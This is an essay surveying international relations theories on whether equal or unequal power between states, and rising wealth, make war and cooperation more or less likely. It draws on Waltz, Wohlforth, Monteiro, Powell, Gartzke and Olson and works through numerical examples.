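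When there are only two great powers, each knows which state threatens it and cannot leave the other to a third party. Each also matches the other mainly by building up its own forces, so it can withstand losing an ally and need not follow one into war. In 1914, when Europe had several great powers, Germany had only one dependable ally among them, Austria-Hungary, and backed it against Serbia rather than risk losing it. In 1956 the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt, with little fear that a quarrel with them would shift the balance of power towards the Soviet Union.

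Waltz accepted that two great powers would overreact to each other, but he thought this less dangerous than the miscalculations of a multipolar system. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) quotes Barry Posen's description of bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction", in which each side counts the other's gains as its own losses. Cold War overreactions included long wars in Korea and Vietnam.

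Other scholars preferred a larger number of major powers. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that a state with many possible rivals can give less attention to a quarrel with any one of them. Morgenthau valued the flexibility of the older European balance, in which states could change sides. In a later book, Mearsheimer added that the most dangerous system is a multipolar one in which one member is strong enough to try to dominate the rest. This could result if several countries catch up but one grows much larger than the others.

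The historical record is not enough to settle whether bipolar systems are more peaceful. The Cold War is the only modern example of a clearly bipolar system, and for most of it both sides had nuclear weapons. Those weapons might have kept the peace among five great powers too. Many scholars describe ancient Greece as bipolar, yet Athens fought Sparta for most of 27 years.

### What a state does without an equal

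When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States lost its only peer. Waltz expected other great powers to emerge and restore the balance. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American dominance would be lasting and peaceful. Great powers in earlier systems had fought over who would lead, but Wohlforth thought the American lead was too large for anyone to start such a contest, because no state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States.

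Wohlforth also expected the United States' lead to calm relations among the other powers. The United States could protect its allies, so they had less reason to arm against their neighbours, and once it took sides in a quarrel there would be little doubt which side would win. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs. In 2009 he added that states have less to dispute about status when their ranking is clear.

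Monteiro objected in *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12) that the United States had spent much of this supposedly peaceful period at war. He counted in great-power years, one for each great power in each calendar year.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars begun per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

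The 59 percent represents 13 years at war, in four wars. Two of those years were 1991, for the war over Kuwait, and 1999, for Kosovo. The other 11 were consecutive, starting with Afghanistan in 2001 and overlapping with the war in Iraq, so a single terrorist attack contributed heavily to the total. The Cold War figure also averages a superpower that fought often with one that seldom did. Its 14 war years appear to be those of Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If so, the United States alone was at war for 13 of 44 years, or 30 percent, and its rate after the Cold War was about twice as high, rather than almost four times.

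Monteiro thinks the period is too short to test his theory, and relies more on the mechanism behind it. In a bipolar system, a weak state threatened by one great power can seek protection from the other, which turns the quarrel into a confrontation between the two great powers. In a unipolar system, it has no such protector. If it doubts that the United States will leave it alone, it has to give in or build up its own forces, and the build-up may provoke the attack it feared. Monteiro adds that the United States could avoid such wars by withdrawing from a region, but that states there might then fight each other.

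Wohlforth and Monteiro agree that great powers cannot fight each other while there is only one of them. They differ over how much weight to give the remaining wars, which kill far fewer people than a world war but fall mainly on countries that cannot defend themselves. It is also unclear how much American power has contributed to the peace among large states. John Mueller, writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, attributes that peace to a growing aversion to war. If he is right, large states might have stayed at peace even if power had been more equally distributed.

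### Whether the United States has an equal again

China's growth has made it uncertain which of these arguments applies. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the world is still unipolar. They concede that the United States is less dominant than it was 20 years earlier, but put it safely above China and far above everyone else. They also point out that other countries are doing little to balance against it, and would do more if it had real peers.

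In *The Long Unipolar Moment*, a set of replies in *Foreign Affairs*, Shifrinson (2023) argues that great powers have rarely been close to equal. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the leading states, yet other governments had to plan around them. He takes American efforts to enlist India and Japan against China as evidence that the United States no longer dominates alone. In the same exchange, Anne-Marie Slaughter proposes the European Union as another great power, with total output of 17.8 trillion dollars against China's 19.4 trillion and America's 26.9 trillion.

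Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Shifrinson's standard is so low that Ukraine and Iran would meet it. They add that the European Union cannot command its members' forces as a state would. They call the present system "partial unipolarity" and write that China and Russia now challenge the United States but succeed only against small, less important targets such as Crimea.

Much of this dispute is about how strong a state must be to count as a great power. Lind tried to settle it by comparing each state that scholars agree was a great power between 1820 and 1990 with the leading state of its time. The median great power had only 27 percent of the leader's total output and spent 48 percent as much on its military. In 2023 China had 130 percent of American total output, adjusted for purchasing power, and 32 percent of American military spending. On Beckley's measure, which favours richer populations,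 China scored 36 percent of the American level, against a historical great-power median of 15 percent. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar and defends this position in a later article, *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind, 2025).

Her figures show that a state well below the leader's level can mount a serious challenge, but not that it will choose to. Economic convergence had made Japan able to compete with the United States by 1980, when it scored 32 percent on Beckley's measure, about twice the median for a great power. But its government declined to, and spent only 6 percent as much as the United States on its military that year.

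If Lind is right, balance-of-power theorists have reason to be hopeful, since neither the United States nor China can dominate the other. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon* presents bipolarity as good for Asia and the United States as the only country powerful enough to challenge China there. Robert Keohane, another of the critics in *Foreign Affairs*, doubts that the overall balance of power determines much. He thinks war would most likely start over a particular dispute, and notes that the United States can deter an attack on Japan more easily than one on Taiwan.

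By Lind's figures, the Cold War is also a poor example of peace between economic equals, because Soviet total output peaked at about 44 percent of the American level, far below the usual threshold for parity. The two superpowers were much closer to equal in their ability to destroy each other.

### Nuclear weapons and the link between wealth and security

Before nuclear weapons, a state could protect its cities only by holding off the enemy's army, which took soldiers, factories and money. A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy the attacker's cities. It needs enough weapons that some would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets, and that number need not grow with the attacker's economy.

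Suppose a rich state would gain 5 from conquering a poor one but lose 1,000 if one of its own cities were destroyed. It does better not to attack if the chance of losing a city is above one in 200. The poor state can therefore deter an attack even if its weapons are unreliable and its leaders would probably hesitate to use them.

Monteiro defines "major powers" as states that could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war, a group that includes both China and North Korea. He classes Japan as a minor power because, though far richer than North Korea, it has no nuclear weapons of its own. A poor country with a secure nuclear arsenal therefore doesn't need to catch up economically to be safe from conquest.

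A country that catches up economically has less need to spend its new wealth on a larger army. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), argues that American military dominance could therefore outlast its economic lead, provided that the United States accommodates its competitors' economic growth.

A defending country's threat to fight a war that would destroy it is most believable when its survival is already at stake, and much less believable when the dispute is over a reef, a tariff or a stretch of mountain. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and each may have taken risks because it expected the other to avoid an all-out war.

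Wealth also buys the means to find and destroy an enemy's missiles. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might be able to eliminate Russia's arsenal in a first strike, and better sensors or AI could make smaller arsenals even more vulnerable. As Lind notes, nuclear weapons have not ended competition for influence, so relative wealth still matters a good deal in rivalries short of all-out war.

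### Matching benefits to power

Powell's 1996 paper departs from both camps. In his model, the probability of war depends on how closely the division of benefits matches the division of power, rather than on whether power is equal.

Two states bargain over territory they already divide between them. They take turns proposing a new division, and each can accept the other's offer, reject it or attack. Let *q* be one state's present share, *p* its chance of winning everything in a war and *c* its cost of fighting, as a fraction of the territory's value. That state prefers war to the present division if *p* − *c* > *q*.

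With power and benefits both split 50–50, neither state can gain by fighting. If power shifts to 80–20 while benefits stay at 50–50, a stronger state whose losses from fighting equal 10 percent of the territory's value can expect a war to yield 70 percent of that value, more than the 50 percent it already holds. If benefits also shift to 80–20, the stronger state again cannot gain by fighting, even though it is four times as likely to win as its rival.

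A mismatch does not lead to war by itself, because a weaker state that knew how much fighting would hurt its rival could concede just enough to prevent an attack. In Powell's model, neither state knows this about the other, so the weaker one has to guess. A larger concession makes an attack less likely but leaves the weaker state with less, and it often prefers to concede less and accept some risk of attack.

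Powell works out a case in which each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full value of the territory. If *d* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the probability of war is *d* − *d*² when *d* is at most one half, and one quarter when *d* is larger.

| Division of power | Division of benefits | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 |
| 80–20 | 50–50 | 21% |
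| 80–20 | 80–20 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 80–20 | 16% |
| 50–50 | 80–20 | 21% |

In the second row, a weaker state whose cost of war is below 0.4 concedes nothing and accepts a 30 percent risk of attack. A state whose cost is 0.6 cuts the risk to 20 percent by giving up a tenth of the territory. The average risk over all possible costs is 21 percent. These percentages depend on the assumed range of costs, but Powell shows that attack is least likely where power and benefits match, as long as the states are not risk-seeking.

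Each camp is therefore right in a special case. Equal power is safest if the states already divide the benefits equally, and preponderance is safest if the stronger state has most of them. The last row of the table matters most for convergence. Two states have become equally powerful, which a balance-of-power theorist would welcome, but the benefits still reflect the old hierarchy. War is as likely there as in the second row.

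The result also allows a more exact definition of dissatisfaction, which Organski and Kugler did not measure. A state is dissatisfied when *p* − *c* is greater than *q*, whether or not it later goes to war. A leading state can be dissatisfied as well as a rising one. Nuclear weapons can make an unfair division bearable by raising *c*, a state's losses from war. If the stronger state has 80 percent of the power and half the benefits, it is satisfied whenever *c* is greater than 0.3.

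Measuring *q* for real states is much harder, and Powell offers no method. His conclusion also depends on how states bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept the result or fight. The distribution of power has no effect on the probability of war in that model. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 looks more like Fearon's model than like an exchange of offers.

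Powell notes that his analysis applies to any international order the two states might bargain over, so the benefits can include votes and trade rules as well as land. Suppose that B's chance of winning a war equals its share of A and B's combined output, and that B starts with 38 percent of both the output and the benefits. If the division of benefits never changes, the probability of war in Powell's worked case is about 10 percent when the two economies are equal and 24 percent when incomes per head are equal. The risk keeps rising after the economies are equal because B's power keeps growing while its share of the benefits stays fixed.

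International institutions adjust slowly to changes in power. China has about 6 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, while the United States has about 16 percent, a much wider gap than the one between their economies. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. Voting shares are easy to divide, although every increase for one member means a smaller share for others. Territory is harder to hand over because people live on it, and status may be the hardest to divide because two states cannot both rank first.

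Promptly adjusting the division of benefits to match present power would not remove every danger. Powell's model holds power fixed, so it leaves out the commitment problem, in which a declining state attacks because it expects worse terms later. Adjustment works better when convergence is slow enough for governments to revise the division several times.

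## The case that richer countries have less to fight over

In Powell's model, two states bargain over territory, and he assumes that both want it. Some scholars think countries want territory less as they grow rich, because conquest stops being profitable and trade supplies most of what conquest used to bring. If they are right, convergence makes the world safer by making poor countries prosperous, and it hardly matters that those countries also become equal to the rich ones.

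On this view, relations between two countries should become more peaceful if the wealth gap closes because the poorer one grows, but not if it closes because the richer one stagnates. One economy overtaking the other should have no separate effect on the risk of conflict.

### Why conquest pays less

Richard Rosecrance argued in the 1980s that countries gain less from conquest when the territory they seize has a rich economy. An army that takes the fields of a farming economy takes most of its income. In a rich economy, most income comes from what people know and how firms organise them. An occupier can seize an office block, but the engineers may emigrate, or stay and work badly. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, quotes Rosecrance's later verdict that developed countries "would rather plumb the world market than acquire territory".

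Gartzke adds that conquest becomes more expensive as a country develops, because wages rise and occupying a hostile population takes a lot of soldiers. The raw materials those soldiers might seize, meanwhile, have tended to get cheaper.

Suppose an occupier needs one soldier for every 50 inhabitants and can take only what the land and minerals yield. A soldier costs a poor country 5,000 dollars a year and a rich one 500,000. Land and minerals yield 500 dollars a year per inhabitant in a poor country and 1,800 in a rich one. The 1,800 is 3 percent of the rich country's income per person, which is 60,000 dollars.

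| Occupier | Occupied country | Yield per inhabitant (dollars) | Soldiers' cost per inhabitant (dollars) | Yearly result (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 500 | 100 | 400 gain |
| Poor | Rich | 1,800 | 100 | 1,700 gain |
| Rich | Poor | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 loss |
| Rich | Rich | 1,800 | 10,000 | 8,200 loss |

The figures are invented and leave out the cost of winning the war, but they suggest the occupier's wealth matters more than the victim's. The most tempting target is a rich country with valuable land and a poorer neighbour strong enough to seize that land. Iraq was much poorer per head than Kuwait when it invaded in 1990, and Gartzke notes that Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's cash reserves as well as its oil.

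The table also leaves out any taxes an occupier could collect from the people it rules. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless occupier can collect them, and pointed to how much Nazi Germany extracted from France and other industrial countries. In the last row, the rich occupier would break even if it could take about 14 percent of the inhabitants' income. Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that the most advanced economies are harder to exploit, because coercion stifles the innovation they depend on and multinational firms spread production over so many countries that no single conquest captures it. Much depends on how productive skilled people would be under a government they hate, which is untested because nobody has occupied a large, modern service economy.

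In 2011, Gartzke and Dominic Rohner extended the argument to empires. New technology first let some states conquer distant places. Later, rising wages made colonies more expensive to hold, and economic development made their land and minerals less worth having.

The source of a country's wealth matters as well as the amount. States that get at least a tenth of their total output from net oil exports enter militarised disputes at over 1.5 times the rate of other states, and are often the aggressors. An oil field keeps producing under a new owner, and so could machines if AI let them earn what skilled people earn now. Prosperity can also make a country a more attractive target. *Economics and Conflict*, a review by Schneider (2010, updated 2023), describes a model by Fearon in which gains from trade make peace more valuable but also enlarge the prize for a successful attacker.

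### Trade, finance and believable threats

An older argument for peace among prosperous countries is that war would interrupt their trade. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, object that the prospect of losing trade affects both sides' bargaining. If one country is reluctant to fight, the other can demand more from it, so the risk of war may not change.

In their example, two countries dispute 100 dollars and have equal chances of winning a fight. Fighting costs the first country 20. It costs the second between 0 and 40, and only the second knows how much. If the first offers 30, the second fights whenever its cost is below 20, which is half the time. Now suppose peace also brings each country 10 from trade. The first cuts its offer to 20, trade makes up the difference, and the chance of war is still one half.

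However, the first country would do better to offer 40 in both cases. Without trade, this lowers the chance of war to a quarter and raises the first country's average payoff from 50 to 52.50. With trade, it always satisfies the second country and gives the first 70, compared with 60 from an offer of 20. War then never happens, because the first country would also lose its trade in a war and so has reason not to bargain too hard. Schneider reports that Polachek and Xiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 critique of the model. He adds that, according to Spaniel and Malone, the conclusion holds when a country is unsure what fighting would cost its rival, but not when it is unsure how much the rival values the prize.

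Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties promote peace by giving governments a way to prove they are willing to fight. A government can damage its economic link with a rival even though this hurts its own economy, which a bluffer would be less willing to do. The rival then makes a better offer, and the two avoid a war. Capital markets suit this purpose especially well because investors react quickly to small changes in political risk.

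One of their examples is the 1911 crisis over Morocco. France sent troops to Fez, Germany demanded compensation, and war looked close. France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks, which set off a financial crisis by September, and Germany accepted a French protectorate in November. The other example is Suez, where in November 1956 the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain lost 15 percent of its reserves within a month and ordered a ceasefire the day after the selling began. Suez is the weaker example because selling pounds cost the United States very little. Britain probably gave way because of the damage to its own economy, which is closer to the older argument about the economic cost of conflict.

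The statistical test covers pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1951 to 1985, and counts 622 cases in which a militarised dispute began. Close financial and monetary ties usually went with fewer disputes, while trade and shared democracy had marginal or no detectable effects. The researchers could not observe the signals, so they inferred them from how few disputes arose among countries able to send them. Schneider also objects that the model leaves out the investors and firms whose reactions are supposed to make the signals work.

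Bruce Russett, writing in Boston Review, gives more credit to trade. He looked at roughly 200,000 cases from after the Second World War, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Pairs that traded heavily were about two and a half times less likely to have a dispute than pairs that traded little or not at all, and trade restrained countries more than wealth alone did. Convergence could still weaken this restraint by giving every country more trading partners to choose from. In a model by Martin and colleagues that Schneider discusses, a country with many partners loses less by quarrelling with any one of them. A later reanalysis found that the evidence for this effect depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

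### Markets or democracy

Michael Mousseau puts more weight on how people earn a living. In his account, people in poor countries depend mainly on relatives and patrons, while people in rich market economies depend on contracts with strangers. People who depend on contracts want a government that enforces them fairly, and they want order abroad because many of their customers and suppliers are there. He therefore expects the governments of rich market economies to help each other keep order as well as avoid fighting each other.

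Mousseau studied which states fought on the same side between 1919 and 1992. Pairs of economically developed democracies did so more than eight times as often as other pairs. Pairs of democracies with incomes below 8,050 dollars a head, which made up 77 percent of all democratic pairs, appeared less likely to do so than other kinds of states. This supports the idea that prosperity helps countries cooperate, at least in war. But a few large coalitions can produce many pairs. The United States and the 33 countries that joined it against Iraq in 1991 make 561. Many rich democracies were also American allies for much of the period, and might have fought together for that reason alone.

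*The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) challenged the view, held by many political scientists, that democracy itself explains why democracies have seldom if ever fought wars against each other. Gartzke took the usual statistical test, which follows pairs of states year by year after 1950, and added measures of income per head, open financial markets and similar interests. He judged interests by how similarly two countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly. He could then no longer detect any effect of democracy. He later reached a similar result with records of international crises, which reflect national leaders' decisions better than minor clashes do.

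Allan Dafoe disputed the 2007 result in a 2011 article. He found that it depended on the loss of observations from before 1966 and from certain communist countries, on controls for region, and on how Gartzke had accounted for the passage of time. When he changed these, democracy mattered again. Russett's figures also show a large effect. A very democratic country and a very autocratic one are over two and a half times as likely to have a dispute as two very democratic countries.

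The disagreement matters most for convergence when a country grows rich without becoming democratic. Gartzke's result suggests that growth and open markets could be enough for peace. Russett did not expect China to become a democracy soon, and he recommended drawing it into trade and international organisations. He accepted much of the power transition argument, warning that a dangerous rivalry could otherwise develop once China's total output matched America's.

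### A dangerous middle

For decades, studies found no clear link between a country's income per head and how often it fights other countries. One possible reason is that development reduces a country's interest in taking territory but also helps it afford the ships, aircraft and supply lines needed to fight.

Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, expected the poorest states to keep the peace because they are too weak to press their claims, and the richest because they no longer want to. States in between, they reasoned, have both the means and the motive. They examined the records of all states from 1870 to 1992, individually rather than in pairs. States at a middle level of development were the most likely to start or join militarised disputes, including disputes over territory and those that killed soldiers in battle. High development also weakened the tendency of strong states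 with growing populations to get into disputes. *Violent Adolescence* attributes the added risk to population growth rather than to crowding.

So a world in which poor countries catch up may become more dangerous before it becomes safer. Suppose that each poor or rich country has a 2 percent chance of entering a dispute in a given year, and each middle-income country has a 6 percent chance. In a world of 100 poor countries and 20 rich ones, an average of 2.4 countries enter a dispute each year. When half of the poor countries become middle-income, the average rises to 4.4. When all of them are rich, it returns to 2.4. Convergence makes the world safer in the end only if rich countries are more peaceful than very poor ones, not just than middle-income ones.

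The faster a country grows, the sooner it leaves the risky range of incomes. If that range ran from 5,000 to 25,000 dollars a head, a country would take about 24 years to cross it at 7 percent growth a year and 41 years at 4 percent. Slow convergence gives two rivals more time to strike bargains as power shifts between them, but it also keeps the growing country in the risky range for longer, and a country that stalls halfway stays there. On these assumed figures, B would have an income of 18,000 dollars a head when its total output reached 80 percent of A's, so it would still be in the range. For very populous countries, the period that worries power transition theorists may therefore overlap with the years spent in the risky range.

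Boehmer and Sobek compare states at different levels of development, but a single country need not follow the same path as it grows. Their period also includes both world wars, when most of the great powers were at what would now count as a middling level, so the peak may partly reflect a few enormous conflicts. The evidence is more reassuring for pairs of developing countries between 1951 and 2000. Disputes were rarer when the less developed country in the pair had a higher level of development, while democracy had no detectable effect. However, that test assumed a straight-line relationship, so it would have missed any peak at middling levels.

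Income has a much clearer effect on conflict within countries. Gartzke cites many studies that found civil war far more common in poor countries. One of them, by Fearon and Laitin, found that income had a strong effect even after controlling for ethnicity, religion, region and type of government. Terrorism may follow a different pattern. *The Curvilinear Effects of Economic Development on Domestic Terrorism* (Boehmer and Daube, 2013) found the most domestic attacks at middling levels of development, and attributed this to the upheaval of replacing a traditional economy with a modern one.

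### What rich countries still fight over

Gartzke found in 2006 that development makes countries less willing to fight over territory and more inclined to fight far from home over policy, such as how another government behaves or who runs it. The United States, for example, has not tried to annex a neighbour for a long time, but it has fought the four wars that Monteiro cites in his case against unipolarity. A rich country may therefore pose little threat to its neighbours but a considerable one to weak governments thousands of miles away.

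Gartzke argues that wars over policy are usually less deadly than wars over land or oil. Countries have more reason to fight together over policy, because many can benefit from the same change, whereas the others can't have land or oil that one of them takes. He contrasts Iraq, which fought alone for Kuwait's wealth in 1991, with the large coalition that fought to restore the border. In three conflict datasets, he finds that battle deaths on both sides fall as a country's development rises. Better armour and medicine could explain why a rich country loses fewer soldiers, but not why its enemy does too, which makes Gartzke's explanation more plausible. He makes an exception for the few wars over policies that rich states regard as fundamental, including the world wars.

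If rich countries fight mostly over policy, it matters whether they come to want the same policies. The best evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in many countries what they care about. In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Jackson and Medvedev analysed how about 406,000 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, which supports the idea that equal wealth goes with similar aims. Yet as most countries grew richer, their values moved further apart. In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Talhelm (2026) puts the overall increase in variation at 28 percent.

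The widest new gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. A richer world might therefore contain several prosperous regions that disagree about how people should live.

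Talhelm suggests that wealth lets each culture develop in its own direction. He points to China, where provinces with a history of rice farming have more three-generation households and fewer people living alone than wheat-growing ones. The correlation between rice farming and this kind of family life rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although the rice provinces grew slightly faster. With only about 30 provinces, a change of that size could easily be chance. Talhelm also cites Hong Kong and Canada as an example of divergence, but they moved closer together on the question he chose. The share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada.

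Timing also makes the survey a poor test of convergence. In the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Incomes across the world began to converge only in about 2000, so much of the divergence in values came before poor countries had started to catch up. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on national cultures, reports that values favouring personal freedom have risen in almost all the countries surveyed, and fastest in those with knowledge economies. If slower-growing countries follow the same path later, the gap in values could narrow.

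These questions are also only distantly related to foreign policy. Governments rarely go to war over divorce law, and agreement about what is valuable can cause a war. Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and their armies fought over it for years.

### Leaders who want land anyway

Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion*, shortly before the First World War, that conquest was no longer profitable. The great powers traded with and invested in one another, yet they went to war in 1914. Angell later insisted that he had called such a war futile, not impossible. A defender of the capitalist peace can add that the powers of 1914 were only moderately rich by modern standards. That fits Boehmer and Sobek's results, but one could easily excuse any war between trading states by deciding afterwards that they had not been rich enough.

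Leaders may also keep wanting land after it has stopped being useful. Gartzke points out that Hitler demanded farmland in the east while Germans were leaving their farms there for jobs in Hamburg and the Ruhr. He sees Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as similarly backward-looking and thinks it does little to change the longer trend. Russia also depends heavily on oil and gas, so it is not a good example of an economy built on skills. Even so, the invasion showed that one leader's beliefs about territory can outweigh the economic case against taking it.

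A less valuable prize would also ease the commitment problem, which can cause war even between countries that don't want to conquer anyone. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100, war cost each side 10, and the declining state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3. If the prize were worth less than 25, the declining state would keep the peace despite the same loss of power. Economic development could plausibly reduce the value of a coal field or a strip of farmland by that much. It is less likely to do so for a strait that a country's trade depends on, or for an ally whose loss would leave the country exposed.

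## Who pays for international cooperation when wealth evens out

Governments that don't want to fight each other can still fail to deal with a problem they share. Every country benefits from safe sea lanes, a stable climate and a lender that steps in during a financial panic, whether or not it helped pay for them, so each would like the others to pay. A country far richer than the rest may pay anyway, out of self-interest. As the rest catch up, it may stop paying, but more countries can then afford to contribute.

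In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He described a stabiliser as a country that keeps its markets open to goods nobody else will buy, goes on lending abroad during a slump and supplies cash in a banking panic. He concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer" (quoted in E-International Relations). Other scholars added Britain's role in nineteenth-century trade and America's after 1945, and concluded that the world economy is open and orderly when a single state dominates it. Their view, hegemonic stability theory, is the economic counterpart of Wohlforth's claim that American dominance kept the great powers at peace. The theory rests on very few cases, and Keohane noted in *The demand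 for international regimes* (1982) that researchers were already questioning whether Britain had been a hegemon.

### Why a dominant country might pay alone

Hegemonic stability theorists take their logic from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a public good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the world, and each country benefits in proportion to its wealth. A country with 40 percent of the world's wealth gains 120, so it will buy the good even if nobody helps. If five countries have 20 percent each, each gains only 60 and none will buy it alone, though any two would gain by splitting the cost.

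The dominant country gains only 20 after paying, while each of the four others, with 15 percent, gains 45 without paying. It therefore has good reason to make the others contribute, and a state rich enough to pay for everyone may also be strong enough to force them to. Critics of the theory point out that its supporters tend to assume the dominant country will be generous.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies the same reasoning to alliances, whose members choose how much to spend. A large ally might buy 100 units of defence if it were alone, and a small one 20. Once the large ally has bought its 100, the small one has more protection than it would have bought for itself, and no reason to add to it. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies together spend too little and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. They supported both claims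 with figures from NATO and the United Nations.

Zeckhauser later listed some reasons why small allies spend anything on defence. Free protection leaves them better off, so they can afford a little more defence, and the largest ally can press them to contribute. Some also have their own purposes. Portugal, for example, spent 7.7 percent of its output on its military while it was holding on to its colonies. He thought that overall the United States was getting about as much help as it should have expected.

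If convergence made the two allies in the example equal, and each would buy 60 units alone, they could split the cost evenly, which would be fairer. But they would probably buy only 60 units between them instead of 100, which would weaken the alliance.

However, both examples hold total wealth fixed, so the leader becomes poorer as the others become richer. In real convergence, most of the change usually comes from growth in the poorer countries. Suppose the leader keeps its 40 units of wealth while the other four countries grow from 15 units each to 40, raising the world's total from 100 to 200. If the good is still worth 3 for every unit of wealth, each of the five gains 120 from it, and any of them would buy it alone. The leader has as much reason to pay as before, although it may now wait to see whether another country will.

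If the cost also grows, say to 200, then once again no country would pay alone, though any two together would. A vaccine costs about the same to discover however rich the world is, but a larger world economy has more ships to protect and usually more emissions to cut. Convergence should therefore harm cooperation on vaccine research less than cooperation on the climate.

### Small groups and lasting institutions

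Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that the theory describes only a special case. Its supporters assume that states cannot act together, so a shared good is provided only if one state is willing to pay for it alone. Snidal showed that if a few states can act together, the decline of a hegemon can leave the world better off and divide the benefits more fairly. For example, suppose a good costs 100 and is worth 200 to the world. A country with 40 percent of the wealth would receive 80 of that benefit, too little to justify buying the good alone. Three countries with 20 percent each would receive 120 in total, so they could buy it together.

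But a small group of payers may stay small, because the arrangement with the fewest payers holds together most easily. In the earlier example, five equal countries share a good that costs 100 and is worth 300, or 60 to each. If two of them pay 50 each, each comes out 10 ahead, and neither can drop out without losing the good. The other three gain 60 for nothing. If all five pay 20, each comes out 40 ahead, but any one of them can stop paying, knowing that the other four would still find the good worth buying.

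The number of countries that catch up also matters. With 100 equal countries, each would gain 3 from the good, and 34 of them would be needed to cover the cost. Since only a handful of countries are populous enough to rival the United States, convergence would look more like the example with five.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* presents the G7 as a real group of this kind, which jointly stabilises the world economy. But the G7 is an easy case because its members were mostly American allies. The 2008 financial crisis was a harder one, because the G7 no longer had a large enough share of the world's money. Leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, met instead, and in 2009 they agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending resources. China offered up to 50 billion dollars, and Brazil, India and Russia up to 10 billion each. Convergence had brought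 in new payers, and they wanted more votes in return. Members agreed on new voting shares in 2010, which raised China's share by about two percentage points, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it.

Keohane replied to the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that the institutions a hegemon sets up can last after it declines, because keeping an institution going is easier than building one. He had accepted in a 1982 article that large states have more reason than small ones to supply public goods and to organise their supply. An institution gives governments regular meetings, agreed rules and information about who has contributed. It also makes them deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that cheats risks losing the others' cooperation later. Keohane pointed to the arrangements for trade and money, which survived the relative decline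 of the United States in the 1970s. However, the United States was still much the largest economy then, so those arrangements had not yet had to work without a leader.

Some critics also doubt that open trade is a public good. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) describes three assumptions of the theory that critics dispute: that a dominant state would want free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that its supply depends on one dominant member. A country can close its market to a partner that keeps its own market closed, but it cannot limit the benefits of a stable climate to the countries that paid for it. If the critics are right, cooperation on trade should survive convergence more easily than cooperation on the climate.

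### Who gains more from a deal

So far we have assumed that each country cares only about its own gain. Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that countries also care about what their partner gains, since a partner that gains more may become a stronger rival. He wrote the value of a deal to a country as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much the country cares about the difference. If a deal gives one country 10 and its partner 15, the first country refuses when *k* is above 2. If the partner would get 30, the first country refuses when *k* is above 0.5.

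Powell argued in 1991 that *k*, a government's sensitivity to relative gains, need not be fixed. A government that cares only about its own prosperity will still worry about relative gains if its partner could use an advantage to win a war later. If war would be too destructive for either side to contemplate, this worry disappears, and both governments can judge the deal by what they themselves gain. Nuclear weapons should therefore make economic cooperation between rivals easier.

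In the same year, Snidal showed that relative gains matter less as the number of comparable states grows. A country might care only about how its gain compares with its rivals' average gain. If it has one rival, a deal that gives the country 10 and the rival 15 leaves the country 5 behind. If it has four rivals and signs the same deal with only one of them, the rivals gain 3.75 on average and the country is 6.25 ahead. If it refuses the deal, that rival may sign with someone else, and the country then falls behind both.

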